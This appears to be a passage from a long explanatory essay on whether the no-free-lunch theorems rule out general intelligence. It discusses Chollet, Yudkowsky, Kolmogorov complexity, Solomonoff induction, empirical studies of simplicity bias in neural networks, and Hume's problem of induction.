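Chollet's argument from the theorem took up only a few sentences of his essay, and he left one of its premises out. In full, it goes like this:

1. Intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, which is a definite method for getting from information to answers.
2. No problem-solving algorithm does better than chance across all possible problems.
3. An intelligence is general only if it does better than chance across all possible problems. (This is the premise he did not state.)
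4. Therefore, no intelligence is general.

People who expect powerful AI have little reason to dispute the first premise, since they think a program can be intelligent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorems would not apply to human reasoning if it involves judgement that no fixed rule captures, but this exception would not cover software.

The second premise is true if "across all possible problems" means "on average, with every problem weighted equally". It is also true if it means "on every single problem", because every breakfast method gets everything wrong in one of the eight histories. On either reading, a method can still do better than chance on many problems, as every breakfast method does in half of the histories.

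The argument fails at the third premise. If "general" meant what this premise requires, a person, an octopus and a tossed coin would all be equally general, whatever we found out about them. People don't use the word that way. A general practitioner, for example, does not have to be able to treat every logically possible disease. Legg and Hutter define intelligence in terms of "a wide range of environments" and do not require equal weights for all of them.

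Chollet also concluded that if intelligence is an algorithm, we can understand it only in relation to a specific problem. This doesn't follow either, because many sets of problems contain more than one problem but not every possible problem. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky wrote that humans solve a specific class of problems that is "potentially very, very broad".

Two years after the essay, Chollet (2019) no longer relied on the third premise. He wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that "every possible problem" in the theorem refers to an even distribution, and that the tasks relevant to our universe would not fit it. He still held that human intelligence is highly specialised, but now based this on evidence about humans. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple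 rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He concluded that general intelligence is a matter of degree and depends on a range of tasks that someone has to specify, and Yudkowsky could agree with most of this.

### What an even average assumes

Aaronson objected to Chollet's use of the theorem as soon as the essay came out. He called the theorem the "trivial" statement that nobody can beat brute-force search on random instances of a problem. He wrote that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

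Yudkowsky explained what is wrong with random instances. Suppose a learner starts by treating all sequences of coin tosses as equally likely, then sees a thousand heads in a row. It still gives tails a 50 per cent chance on the next toss, because a thousand heads followed by a tail was as likely at the start as a thousand and one heads. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) gave a similar example in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If all possible histories are weighted equally, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

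Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore argue that an even weighting already assumes that learning is impossible. They build on a 1995 analysis by R. Bharat Rao and colleagues, who called this weighting the definition of a universe in which learning cannot happen. Under it, the next example is still fifty-fifty however many examples a learner has seen, so it is not surprising that all methods of learning are equally good.

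Someone who wants to be fair to all possibilities has to decide what to count as a possibility. In the weather example, if we give equal weight to every sequence of wet and dry days, we are in effect certain that we live in the town where each day is a coin toss, so we are not keeping an open mind. If we instead give equal weight to the three towns, the forecaster who keeps count for a hundred days is right 70 per cent of the time after that, and the other two are right 50 per cent of the time.

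Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure how unusual orderly data are among all possible data. Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Most possible strings of 0s and 1s have no program much shorter than themselves. By the bound they cite, fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 digits or more. An average that weights all data sets equally is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

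Goldblum and colleagues found that real data sets are very different from noise. They used neural networks to compress the correct answers in a variety of data sets, and for most of them the compressed answers took up far less space than random answers would. They also rearranged tables about things like airline delays and clicks into pictures and fed them to networks designed for recognising images. They proved that much of what these networks learned would carry over to new cases, although the tables had nothing in common with photographs. This is evidence that a single bias can suit many real problems that look unrelated, though not that it suits all of them.

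In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Such a set contains, for each of its problems, every problem made by shuffling that problem's values among the options. If it included a height map of the Alps, it would also have to include every map that rearranges the same heights. Only a negligible share of all possible sets meet this condition, and Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problems people face in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

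Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* adds that an argument from these theorems against machine intelligence would prove too much, because it would also apply to human brains, which are physical systems and yet work. Chollet could reply that he did apply it to humans and concluded that they aren't general either. But then the theorems can't show that machines will be limited to human abilities or less. If humans have done so much without being "general" in his sense, machines could do more without it too.

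### Why uneven weights are not enough

Wolpert warns against dismissing the theorems because the real world is orderly. Showing that some problems are more likely than others is not enough to determine which method to use. For example, a cook who repeats dishes and a cook who avoids repeating them are equally far from random, but predicting what they will make next requires opposite methods.

Wolpert supports the warning with another theorem, which shows that all methods also tie on an even average over all possible ways of weighting the problems, called priors. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he writes that, loosely speaking, there are "as many priors" for which one method does better than another as the other way round. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies to learning how to learn, so a learner cannot start without a bias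 and pick one up from past problems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has only moved the even weighting up a level, from the histories to the ways of weighting them, and that it is up to him to justify it there too. Indeed, if we average evenly over every possible way of weighting the eight breakfast histories, each history gets a weight of 1/8, which is the same as assuming that the cook tosses a coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also doubt that it means anything to say that the universe produces learning problems with certain probabilities.

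Wolpert and his critics disagree more about what needs justifying than about what happens in practice. In the 1990s he already denied that all methods are equally good in the real world, and in 2020 he wrote that the theorems are not an argument for weighting all problems equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are right that the theorems give us no reason to believe that two methods are equally good, but Wolpert is also right that anyone who prefers one of them needs a reason based on the problems it will be used on.

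Yudkowsky's argument requires our universe to have an order that humans and machines can learn, not merely to be non-random. This is why he specified that the future bears a compactly describable relation to the past. When Lattimore and Hutter answered the theorem by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, Wolpert replied that they had just assumed a different prior. He is right that this is an assumption, but we can at least compare it with what we observe.

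*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that search methods are no longer all equal once simpler problems get more weight, as long as there are enough options to search through. But the proof does not guarantee that the best method will be much better than the others, so a learner may gain little from such an assumption.

### Better methods but no best one

Some no-free-lunch results do not use averages, so objections to even weighting do not affect them. Hilary Putnam, who later wrote about brains in vats, gave an early example in 1963. For any machine that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what the machine predicts, so the machine is always wrong. But if the machine follows a program, so does this sequence, and another machine could predict it perfectly.

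Putnam concluded that there cannot be a cleverest learning machine, and that for every machine there is another that can learn everything the first can "and more besides". Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls results like this "better-but-no-best". He also proves "evil twin" results, in which every method has a counterpart that succeeds in an entirely separate set of cases. Which kind of result holds depends on what counts as success and on which sequences and methods are allowed.

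The results showing that some methods are better than others but none is best fit Yudkowsky's view well. He gave the example of a rule that always puts the chance of heads at 73 per cent, which is ideal for one kind of biased coin. A rule that learns from the record how often heads comes up will soon do nearly as well with that coin, and it can handle coins with other biases. A person can do this too, and can also notice when heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, which a rule that only counts heads would miss. Each of these predictors is more general than the one before it, but none has to be the most general possible. Yudkowsky also pointed out that none of them need do much worse than a fifty-fifty guess if the coin is fair.

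A sceptic can still point to the other half of Belot's results. Any given method eventually gets every digit right for only countably many infinite sequences, as many as there are whole numbers, and fails for uncountably many, which is a larger infinity. Belot proves that successes are also rare, in a more technical sense, among the sequences that a program can generate. This rules out a learner that succeeds with every pattern, but doesn't show how often the patterns a method can learn occur in our world.

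Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that the term "artificial general intelligence" is undefined until someone specifies a set of tasks, how likely each one is, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. He avoids the mistake in Chollet's original argument because he does not claim that artificial general intelligence is impossible. If "general" means able to solve every problem, no program qualifies, since there are problems that no program can solve. If it means able to solve every problem in some narrower class, its meaning depends on the class chosen.

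This is the measurement claim in its weak form, and Majumdar gives good reasons for it. He also proves that a tiny change in how likely the tasks are can stop a system from counting as an AGI. This is a bigger problem for a yes-or-no label than for comparisons between systems. If scores run from 0 to 100, moving 1 per cent of the weight from some tasks to others can change an average score by at most one point. A system just above the pass mark might then fail, but a system thirty points ahead of another would still be well ahead.

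### What the theorems establish

Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a weaker statement that does not depend on even weights. For any method that learns from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other such method does well. This holds in most of the standard mathematical settings for learning, and it means that every such learner has an inductive bias, whether or not its designer chose one. Even Solomonoff induction, an ideal learner that no computer could fully carry out, is no exception. It considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight, but the forum post *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* points out that there are sequences on which it would do worse than chance forever.

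A learner's performance therefore depends on how well its bias fits its environment. This establishes Chollet's performance claim and his weak measurement claim, which Yudkowsky had already accepted, but not his strong measurement claim. To defend the strong claim, he would need evidence about the environments we care about.

He might still be right that broad ability is hard to achieve. Another forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, calls the theorems uninteresting because we only need systems that do well in almost all environments, but raises the possibility that generalising is very hard for some other reason. The theorems cannot settle this because they do not specify how orderly our world is or how much of that order a single bias can capture.

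## What it means for the future to be regular given the past

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky's case depends on the future having a compactly describable relation to the past. People often say more loosely that nature is orderly or that the future resembles the past. They might mean that frequencies stay the same, that laws stay the same, or that the world's history has a short description, and a world can meet some of these conditions but not others.

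A fair coin has the same even chance of landing heads on every flip, this year and next. But a typical record of 1,000 flips has no description much shorter than the record itself, and memorising it doesn't help anyone predict the next flip. Suppose instead that a machine shows heads on every prime-numbered flip and tails on the rest. That one-line rule determines every flip, but the frequency of heads keeps falling. The machine shows 25 heads in the first 100 flips, 168 in the first 1,000 and 78,498 in the first million, which is a drop from 25 per cent to less than 8. Anyone who expects the frequency to stay constant will keep overestimating it.

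Astronauts on the Moon have a similar problem. The Moon has no air, and they weigh a sixth of what they did on Earth, so many of the frequencies they observed on Earth are a poor guide to what will happen there. But the laws of physics are the same. In Yudkowsky's example, an electron on the Moon has the same charge as every electron physicists have measured on Earth.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Goldblum and colleagues measured how orderly data are by their Kolmogorov complexity, and the same measure works for the relation between past and future. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists entirely of nines, and a program of one line can print it. The other is random, so a program that prints it has to contain more or less all of its digits. In symbols,

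K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the object, p is a program that produces it, and U is the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs.

A related quantity, K(y | x), is the length of the shortest program that produces y when it can also read x. We can use it to state Yudkowsky's condition exactly. Let x be the observations so far and y the observations from now until some later date. The future is regular given the past if K(y | x) is far smaller than the length of y. For example, suppose someone flips a fair coin 1,000 times and a machine then replays the flips in the same order. The replay has no short description of its own, but a short program that can read the first record can produce the replay by copying it.

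### Grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that we can't predict anything from "the future resembles the past" until we specify in what respects. In one version, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Emeralds that miners dig up in 2031 will be green if they resemble past ones in being green, but blue if they resemble past ones in being grue.

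Goodman answered the obvious objection that grue is an artificial property because its definition mentions a date. "Bleen" is the reverse of grue, meaning blue if first examined before 2030 and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so they would think green was the property whose definition mentions a date.

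The difficulty remains even with the word "compactly", because the length of a description depends on the language. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can be written as a preference for short descriptions in some language. Rathmanner and Hutter note that any string, however irregular, has a complexity of 1 on some reference machine.

The choice of machine affects an object's complexity only by a limited amount. If one machine can run the other's programs using a short translating program, an object's complexity on the first can exceed its complexity on the second by at most the translator's length, however long the object is. A translator between green and grue would be short, since it only has to check a date and swap two words. So a learner who thinks in terms of grue starts with different odds from ours, and seeing a few green emeralds in 2030 would correct them. Emeralds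 examined before 2030 cannot correct them, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until then. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore assume that the reference machine is "natural", without strong built-in preferences for particular strings, and admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of this.

### Four rules for predicting coin flips

Once we have chosen a language, we can ask how much a learner gains from regularity. Yudkowsky ranked his rules for predicting coin flips by how general they are but did not score them. A common score is log loss, under which a rule that gave probability p to what happened loses log₂(1/p) bits. It loses 1 bit if it gave the outcome a 50 per cent chance, 2 bits for 25 per cent, about 0.15 bits for 90 per cent, and nothing if it was certain and right. The total loss over the record also measures compression, because a code based on the rule's predictions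 can store the record in at most about two bits more than that total.

The rule that estimates the frequency of heads from the record is Pierre-Simon Laplace's. After s heads and f tails, it gives heads a probability of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) on the next flip. This follows from Bayesian reasoning if the flips are independent and every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took the Earth to be 5,000 years old, and so the sun to have risen 1,826,213 times. The rule then gives odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it will rise tomorrow. He added that this holds only for someone who knows nothing else about sunrises.

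Rathmanner and Hutter show that Laplace's rule gives a record of s heads and f tails a probability of s! f!/(s + f + 1)!, regardless of the order of the flips. For 1,000 heads in a row, this probability is 1/1,001, so the rule's total log loss is about 10 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for a rule that treats every flip as fair.

Humans come next in Yudkowsky's ranking. We can't calculate a human's log loss, but a simple rule that also allows for repeated patterns can stand in for one. It initially gives probability 1/2 each to Laplace's assumptions and to the hypothesis that the record is a block of flips repeated forever. Blocks of one flip get half of that second share, blocks of two flips get a quarter, and so on, split equally among blocks of the same length. The block HTT therefore starts with a probability of 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/8, or 1/128.

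Here are the total losses in bits on four records. In the two middle columns, the flips are in no particular order.

| Rule | 1,000 heads | 730 heads in 1,000 flips | 500 heads in 1,000 flips | HTT repeated for 999 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% heads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 |
| Always 73% heads | 454 | 841 | 1,172 | 1,409 |
| Laplace's rule | 10 | 846 | 1,005 | 922 |
| Laplace's rule or a repeated block | 3 | 847 | 1,006 | 7 |

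The rule fixed at 73 per cent does best of the four in the second column, which suits it perfectly, but Laplace's rule loses only 5 bits more. Yudkowsky estimated that Laplace's rule would reach around three quarters within a dozen flips and close to 73 per cent after a couple of hundred. With 500 heads there is no bias to learn, and Laplace's rule loses about 4.7 bits more than the fair-coin rule because it still estimates the frequency of heads from the flips.

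On the repeated HTT, Laplace's rule adjusts only to the fraction of heads, which is one third. This adjustment makes it lose 77 fewer bits than the fair-coin rule. The rule that allows for repeated blocks loses 7 bits in total, nearly all in the first few flips, and then predicts almost perfectly for as long as the pattern lasts.

Laplace's rule also predicts poorly when a pattern has no exceptions. After 1,000 heads, it gives only about a 50 per cent chance that the next 1,000 flips will all be heads. Rathmanner and Hutter trace this to the prior, which spreads probability over infinitely many possible biases and assigns none to the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads. The rule with repeated blocks gives that hypothesis some probability from the start, and after 1,000 heads it puts the chance of another 1,000 above 99 per cent.

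### The price of generality

The most general of the four rules is never more than 6 bits behind the best one in any column, while each of the others is hundreds of bits behind in at least one. The reason applies beyond these examples. When a learner combines several rules and gives one of them a starting weight of w, the combination assigns any record at least w times the probability that rule assigns it. It therefore loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than the rule would lose alone. With a weight of one half, the extra loss is at most 1 bit. With a million equally weighted rules, it is at most about 20 bits, whether the record has a thousand flips or a billion.

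A general rule must do worse on some records to do better on others, as the no-free-lunch theorems lead us to expect. No rule has a lower average loss than the fair-coin rule over all possible records of 1,000 flips, weighted equally. Laplace's rule does worse than the fair-coin rule on about 99 per cent of these records, but by less than 5 bits each time. It does better on the remaining 1 per cent, sometimes by hundreds of bits. A small amount of regularity in the world is enough to make Laplace's rule the better choice.

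Counting bits ignores computing time and when mistakes happen. Working out the predictions of a million rules takes much more computing time than working out the predictions of one. Early mistakes can also matter more than later ones, and Yudkowsky made an exception for cases where the first few flips are very important to the learner's survival. For example, a forager learning which mushrooms are poisonous could die from an early mistake, even if the learning method has a low average error over many trials.

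### Solomonoff induction

At the top of Yudkowsky's ranking is Solomonoff induction, the ideal learner that considers every program, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so Solomonoff induction gives a record x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum covers all programs p whose output begins with x, without counting a program again when it only has unused digits added at the end. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that this is the probability of getting x if we toss a coin for each digit of a program and then run the result. Short programs matter most because coin tosses are more likely to produce them.

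The bound on the extra loss from generality applies here too. If some program of n bits produces the record, Solomonoff induction loses at most n bits in total, however long the record is. For example, the 16 characters `print("HTT"*333)` produce the 999 flips in the table. At eight bits per character, the loss would be at most about 128 bits on a reference machine that ran Python. That is much more than the 7 bits for the repeated-block rule, but Solomonoff induction could also learn the prime numbers. For a record a thousand times as long, the program needs only three more characters.

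Nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no general method can determine which programs will eventually produce more output. Even a very short description may be impossible to find in practice. Modern encryption uses programs that stretch a short secret key into a long stream of digits, and as far as anyone knows, no feasible calculation can distinguish this stream from coin flips without the key. The stream's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, so Solomonoff induction would soon predict it, but a real eavesdropper can't. A real learner therefore needs regularities that have short descriptions and that it can find with the computing power it has.

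### Structure in real data

To measure the structure in real data, Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews with bzip2, an ordinary compression program. The compressed file and the program needed to unpack it took up 393.2 megabytes in total. If the reviews had been random data, the probability of compressing them this far would have been less than 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion.

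That alone might show only that some letters are more common than others. But they also shuffled the data before compressing it, and the result took up 836.7 megabytes. Shuffling keeps the letter frequencies but destroys the order, so patterns in the original order had reduced the compressed size by more than half. For recordings of people reading aloud, the compressed sizes were 8.36 gigabytes in the original order and 9.69 after shuffling, a proportionally much smaller difference. A better compression program might have found more structure in both.

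They then tested whether language models assign higher probabilities to simpler number sequences, using sequences defined by short formulas of addition, multiplication and division. For instance, the formula (2 + i) × i, with i starting at 0, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas. Its larger versions assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than its smaller versions did.

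GPT-3 had learned from a vast amount of human writing, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained copies of an older model, GPT-2. They had each model generate binary sequences of 100 symbols, and measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Random sequences averaged 98.36 and the untrained models about 98.00, a statistically significant but very small difference. Trained versions averaged between 46 and 61, so nearly all of the preference for repetition on this test came from training.

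Their work with image-recognition networks suggests that in practice, too, a method can be general without losing much accuracy. A small network recognised 93.8 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a modest collection of small pictures, but only 69.8 per cent in the far larger ImageNet. A bigger network recognised 72.0 and 81.1 per cent, respectively. Goldblum and colleagues combined the two, with a penalty for relying on the bigger one, and the combination scored 93.9 and 81.1 per cent. On a third collection it scored 72.0 per cent, below the small network's 75.2.

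These results are good evidence that the world is not pure noise, but weaker evidence about how orderly it is in general, because people tend to collect data about things they hope to understand. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for all data sets.

### Why neural networks find simple rules

A large neural network can represent an enormous number of rules that fit its training data, and most of them are useless on other data. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) investigated why networks so often learn a useful one. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

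One experiment used rules that give a yes or no answer to each of the 128 possible combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs. A network was trained on the right answers for 64 combinations and had to predict the other 64. About 18 quintillion rules fit those 64 training answers. Changing the spread of the network's random starting values could weaken its bias toward simple rules while still letting it fit the training data perfectly.

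The network with the strong preference made far fewer mistakes than the one with the weakened preference when the right rule was simple, but both did badly when the rule was very complex. A learner that picked at random from all the rules that fitted did no better than chance.

The weakened preference was still strong, making the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times as likely as an average rule. But each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of rules, so a learner has to halve each rule's probability with every bit to offset the increase. The first network's preference was close to this, which is also how Solomonoff induction weights programs. The second network's preference was too weak, so the more numerous complex rules together outweighed the simple ones.

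Mingard and colleagues found the same trend with handwritten digits and small photographs, where networks with a weaker preference for simplicity made more mistakes on new images. The difference shrank when they deliberately mislabelled a quarter or half of the training digits. They infer from the success of neural networks in many sciences that the preference for simplicity matches something deep about the natural world. Their experiments fit that idea but cover only small networks and a few kinds of data. They also think other biases that arise during training probably explain much of the recent progress with models such as GPT-4.

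A preference for simplicity can mislead a learner too. If every photograph of a cow in the training data shows it on grass, the simplest rule that fits the data may be to look for grass, which will fail with a cow on a beach. The link between cows and grass is a real regularity, but only of the places where people took the pictures. Such shortcuts can pass tests on new images from the same source and fail when the source changes. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* therefore recommends distrusting very simple solutions to hard problems.

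### Noise, adversaries and chaos

Yudkowsky considered a universe that avoids structure, where sequences with short descriptions are rarer than they would be by chance. If a coin in that universe avoided long runs, a learner could notice this and bet on tails after several heads. Giving learners nothing to use is therefore hard, because the universe would have to avoid every pattern they could find, including patterns in what it avoids. Even then, Solomonoff induction would do only slightly worse than treating each flip as fair, because its hypotheses include a fair coin.

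An adversary who knows the learner's method is more dangerous, and can always produce the opposite of its prediction, as in Putnam's example. Ebtekar and colleagues add that a rival who anticipates the adversary's choices needs only about as much computing time as the learner, and that the learner's total loss relative to this rival can grow without bound. But a cautious learner can limit the damage. Suppose an adversary always chooses the outcome to which Laplace's rule gives the lower probability, and chooses heads when the probabilities are equal. The flips then alternate between heads and tails. Laplace's rule never gives the actual outcome a probability above one half, yet after 1,000 flips it has lost only 4.7 bits more than the fair-coin rule. The rule with repeated blocks would have lost about 5 bits in total on the same sequence.

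A chaotic system can follow a very short law and still be hard to predict. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. A tiny error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, so even if we know it to fifteen decimal places, our prediction is useless after about fifty steps. If we record only whether each number is above or below a half, the record typically looks just like the flips of a fair coin. The weather is chaotic too, so nobody can forecast in March whether it will rain on the fourth of July. But chaos doesn't limit every prediction in this way, and forecasters can still be confident that July in New York will be warmer than January.

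### Do human environments have learnable patterns?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) challenge Yudkowsky's condition most directly. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because humans and their surroundings are complex systems whose past does not reveal their future.

Their argument uses ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at all possible cases. They take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent per round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and one win and one loss turn 100 dollars into 90, so they lose about 5 per cent per round. If every player starts with 100 dollars,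 their average wealth after 100 rounds is about 13,000 dollars because a few players win huge amounts, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers can only run mathematical models. Machine learning builds a model from past data, and the usual mathematical guarantees that it will work on new data assume that both come from the same distribution. In complex systems such as human societies, they hold, new data always come from a different distribution, because these systems are non-ergodic and keep changing. They conclude that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence or of the environments it deals with. Nor, they argue, can anyone ever obtain the equations and exact starting state needed to simulate a brain, because a brain has about 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They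 do not claim that the mind is more than physical, or that a computer could not simulate a brain if someone supplied the equations and starting state.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantees fail when the distribution changes. But non-ergodic processes can be easy to learn. In Peters's gamble, the chance of winning is the same in every round, and anyone who records wins and losses will soon find it. Laplace's rule also assumes a non-ergodic process, like picking a coin from a bag that contains every possible bias and then flipping it for ever. The average over all the coins is 50 per cent heads, but the flips of the chosen coin settle at its own frequency, and the rule's estimate approaches that frequency as the record grows. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems. In that case, their argument depends on other properties of those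 systems, such as their claim that such systems have no fixed set of possible states, and not on non-ergodicity itself.

A learner can also succeed when the distribution changes. The machine that shows heads on prime numbers never settles at one frequency, but a person who finds the rule can predict it perfectly. Without a guarantee, a learner may fail, and how often it fails depends on whether the changes follow some deeper regularity.

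Landgrebe and Smith also accept that people manage in these environments. They write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. Since they think the brain is entirely physical, they must accept that a physical system can cope with human environments without a complete model of them. They could reply that brains do this in a way that does not amount to carrying out a mathematical model, so computers cannot copy it, but the unpredictability of the environment does not support this claim about brains. A machine would not have to copy every particle of a brain to cope as well as one, just as AlphaGo Zero did not have to copy a human Go player.

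It would not have to predict everything, either. Landgrebe and Smith grant that partial models of complex systems exist, citing language models' mostly correct grammar. Partial models can be very useful. In the table above, the best rule for the coin with 73 per cent heads still loses 841 of 1,000 bits, so most of the record remains unpredictable. But someone who bets a dollar on heads at even odds on each of 1,000 flips will end up 460 dollars ahead. A doctor who cannot predict the course of an illness can often still tell which of two treatments is more likely to help.

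## Whether the expectation of regularity can be justified

Yudkowsky's argument relies on the future bearing a compact relation to the past, and the evidence for this comes from data already collected. Someone can accept that evidence and still ask why the patterns in it should continue. David Hume asked this in the eighteenth century, and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

### Hume's argument

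Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, divided everything people can reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. That three times five equals half of thirty is a relation of ideas, and we can discover it by thought alone, whatever the universe contains. That the next loaf of bread will nourish us is a matter of fact. We believe it because all the bread we have eaten so far did so. Hume's argument that this belief has no foundation in reasoning goes roughly like this:

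1. The record of past loaves does not by itself imply anything about the next one. To get from the record to the prediction, we need a further premise, such as that nature is uniform.
2. Logic cannot supply the premise, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change tomorrow.
3. Experience shows only that nature has been uniform so far. To conclude that it will stay uniform, we must assume that the future will be like the past, which is what we were trying to establish.
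4. Logic and experience are the only places where we could find support for the premise, so we have none.

Hume accepted that people do draw such conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he wanted to know what reasoning they are based on.

### Past success as a reason

Induction has worked in the past, for example in predicting tides. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, calls it naive to justify induction by this success, because inferring future success from past success already uses induction.

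*In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) repeats an argument by the philosopher Wesley Salmon that shows how little we achieve by defending induction by induction. Someone who practises counter-induction always predicts the opposite of what the record suggests, so after a month of dry days she expects rain. She has usually been wrong, but by her own method a long run of failures is a reason to expect success. She can therefore defend counter-induction by counter-induction in the same way.

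A statistician might answer that starting assumptions stop mattering once there is enough evidence, but this is true only of some priors. Ann and Ben, the two weather forecasters, began with very different priors and nearly agreed after 28 days. Schurz points out that with other priors, such as the one that treats all sequences of events as equally likely, no amount of evidence changes the forecast. For any finite amount of evidence, there is also a prior so biased that a learner who starts with it learns nothing from that evidence. If Ben had given the sticky hypothesis one chance in a billion, the same 28 days would have left his forecast at practically 50 per cent.

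We could also look for a general procedure that checks whether our assumptions are good enough. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that we would then have to justify our choice of procedure. The paper accepts that the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply under reasonable assumptions about the problems, but adds that people who dismiss the theorems as technicalities miss this wider lesson.

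### Whether evolution could have taught us

Perhaps we inherited the expectation that nature is regular rather than inferring it. Animals whose brains expected the wrong things would have left fewer descendants, so natural selection could have given us this expectation without our having to learn it.

Ebtekar and colleagues tested this idea with a toy model based on their example of an unknown rule for the whole numbers from 0 to 18. There are 19¹⁹ possible rules. In the model, an infinite population of creatures each has one of these rules fixed in its genes. One number comes up each day, and only the creatures whose rule leaves it unchanged survive. The numbers on the first four days are 4, 8, 11 and 0. After the third day, only one creature in 6,859 is still alive, and every survivor has been right all three times.

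Suppose the population started evenly spread over all possible rules. The survivors of the first three days are then evenly spread over the 19¹⁶ rules that fit those days, so only one in 19 survives the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first. Selection has removed nearly all the creatures without making the rest any better at new numbers.

A small unevenness at the start changes this. Suppose that one creature in a thousand has the rule that leaves every number unchanged, and that the others are evenly spread. These are the percentages of living creatures that survive each day:

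| Day | Number | Even start | One in a thousand starts with the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 11 | 5.3 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.3 | 88 |

Selection can therefore make a useful bias much more common, but it cannot create one in a population that starts out evenly spread. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution had an uneven start. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, perhaps even before life began, so functions that a simple circuit can compute would have turned up more often than others. This plausibly explains how evolution came to produce good learners, but it does not answer Hume, because we know about molecules by induction.

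The same counting applies to learning from experience which kinds of problems to expect. Wolpert considered recording how well various search methods do on real problems and training a learning program on the results to find out which method suits the real world. The no-free-lunch theorem for learning applies to that program too. In the example with 19 numbers, suppose a learner has solved a thousand problems and the rule was simple every time. The next problem could still have any of about 2 × 10²⁴ rules. If all sequences of problems count equally, a simple rule is no more likely on the next problem than it was on the first.

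### Following the forecasters with the best records

Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, tried to justify induction by arguing that it is the best we can do if we want to make successful predictions, rather than by showing that it will succeed. Schurz describes this as showing that a method is optimal, meaning that it does at least as well as any other available method, rather than reliable, meaning that it does better than chance. An optimal method may still do badly in a world that nobody can predict.

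Reichenbach's argument failed because he could not rule out a clairvoyant who does better than induction. Schurz therefore applies induction to prediction methods instead of events and calls this meta-induction. A meta-inductivist records how well every available forecaster has done and uses these records to combine their forecasts. If a clairvoyant predicted better than scientists, the meta-inductivist would soon follow the clairvoyant.

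Copying whoever has the best record is not enough. Suppose one forecaster always predicts rain, another always predicts a dry day, and the weather alternates, starting with a dry day. A third forecaster copies the leader and chooses rain when there is a tie. On the first day she says rain, and it is dry. The dry forecaster now leads, so she says dry on the second day, and it rains. The scores are level again, and the pattern repeats. She is wrong every day, although each of the forecasters she copies is right half the time.

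Schurz recommends a weighted average of all the forecasts instead. Each method's weight is exp(ηS), where S is its total score so far and η is √(8 ln m / (n + 1)), with m the number of methods and n the number of rounds played. Because η shrinks as n grows, a one-point lead matters less and less, but a method that falls far behind still soon loses almost all its influence. In the alternating weather, the average settles close to a 50 per cent chance of rain, and its score per day approaches half a point, the same as the two forecasters' scores.

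Mathematicians have proved that this works for every possible sequence of events, even when an adversary chooses them. If scores run from 0 to 1 per round, then

best method's average score − meta-inductivist's average score ≤ 1.77 √(ln m / n).

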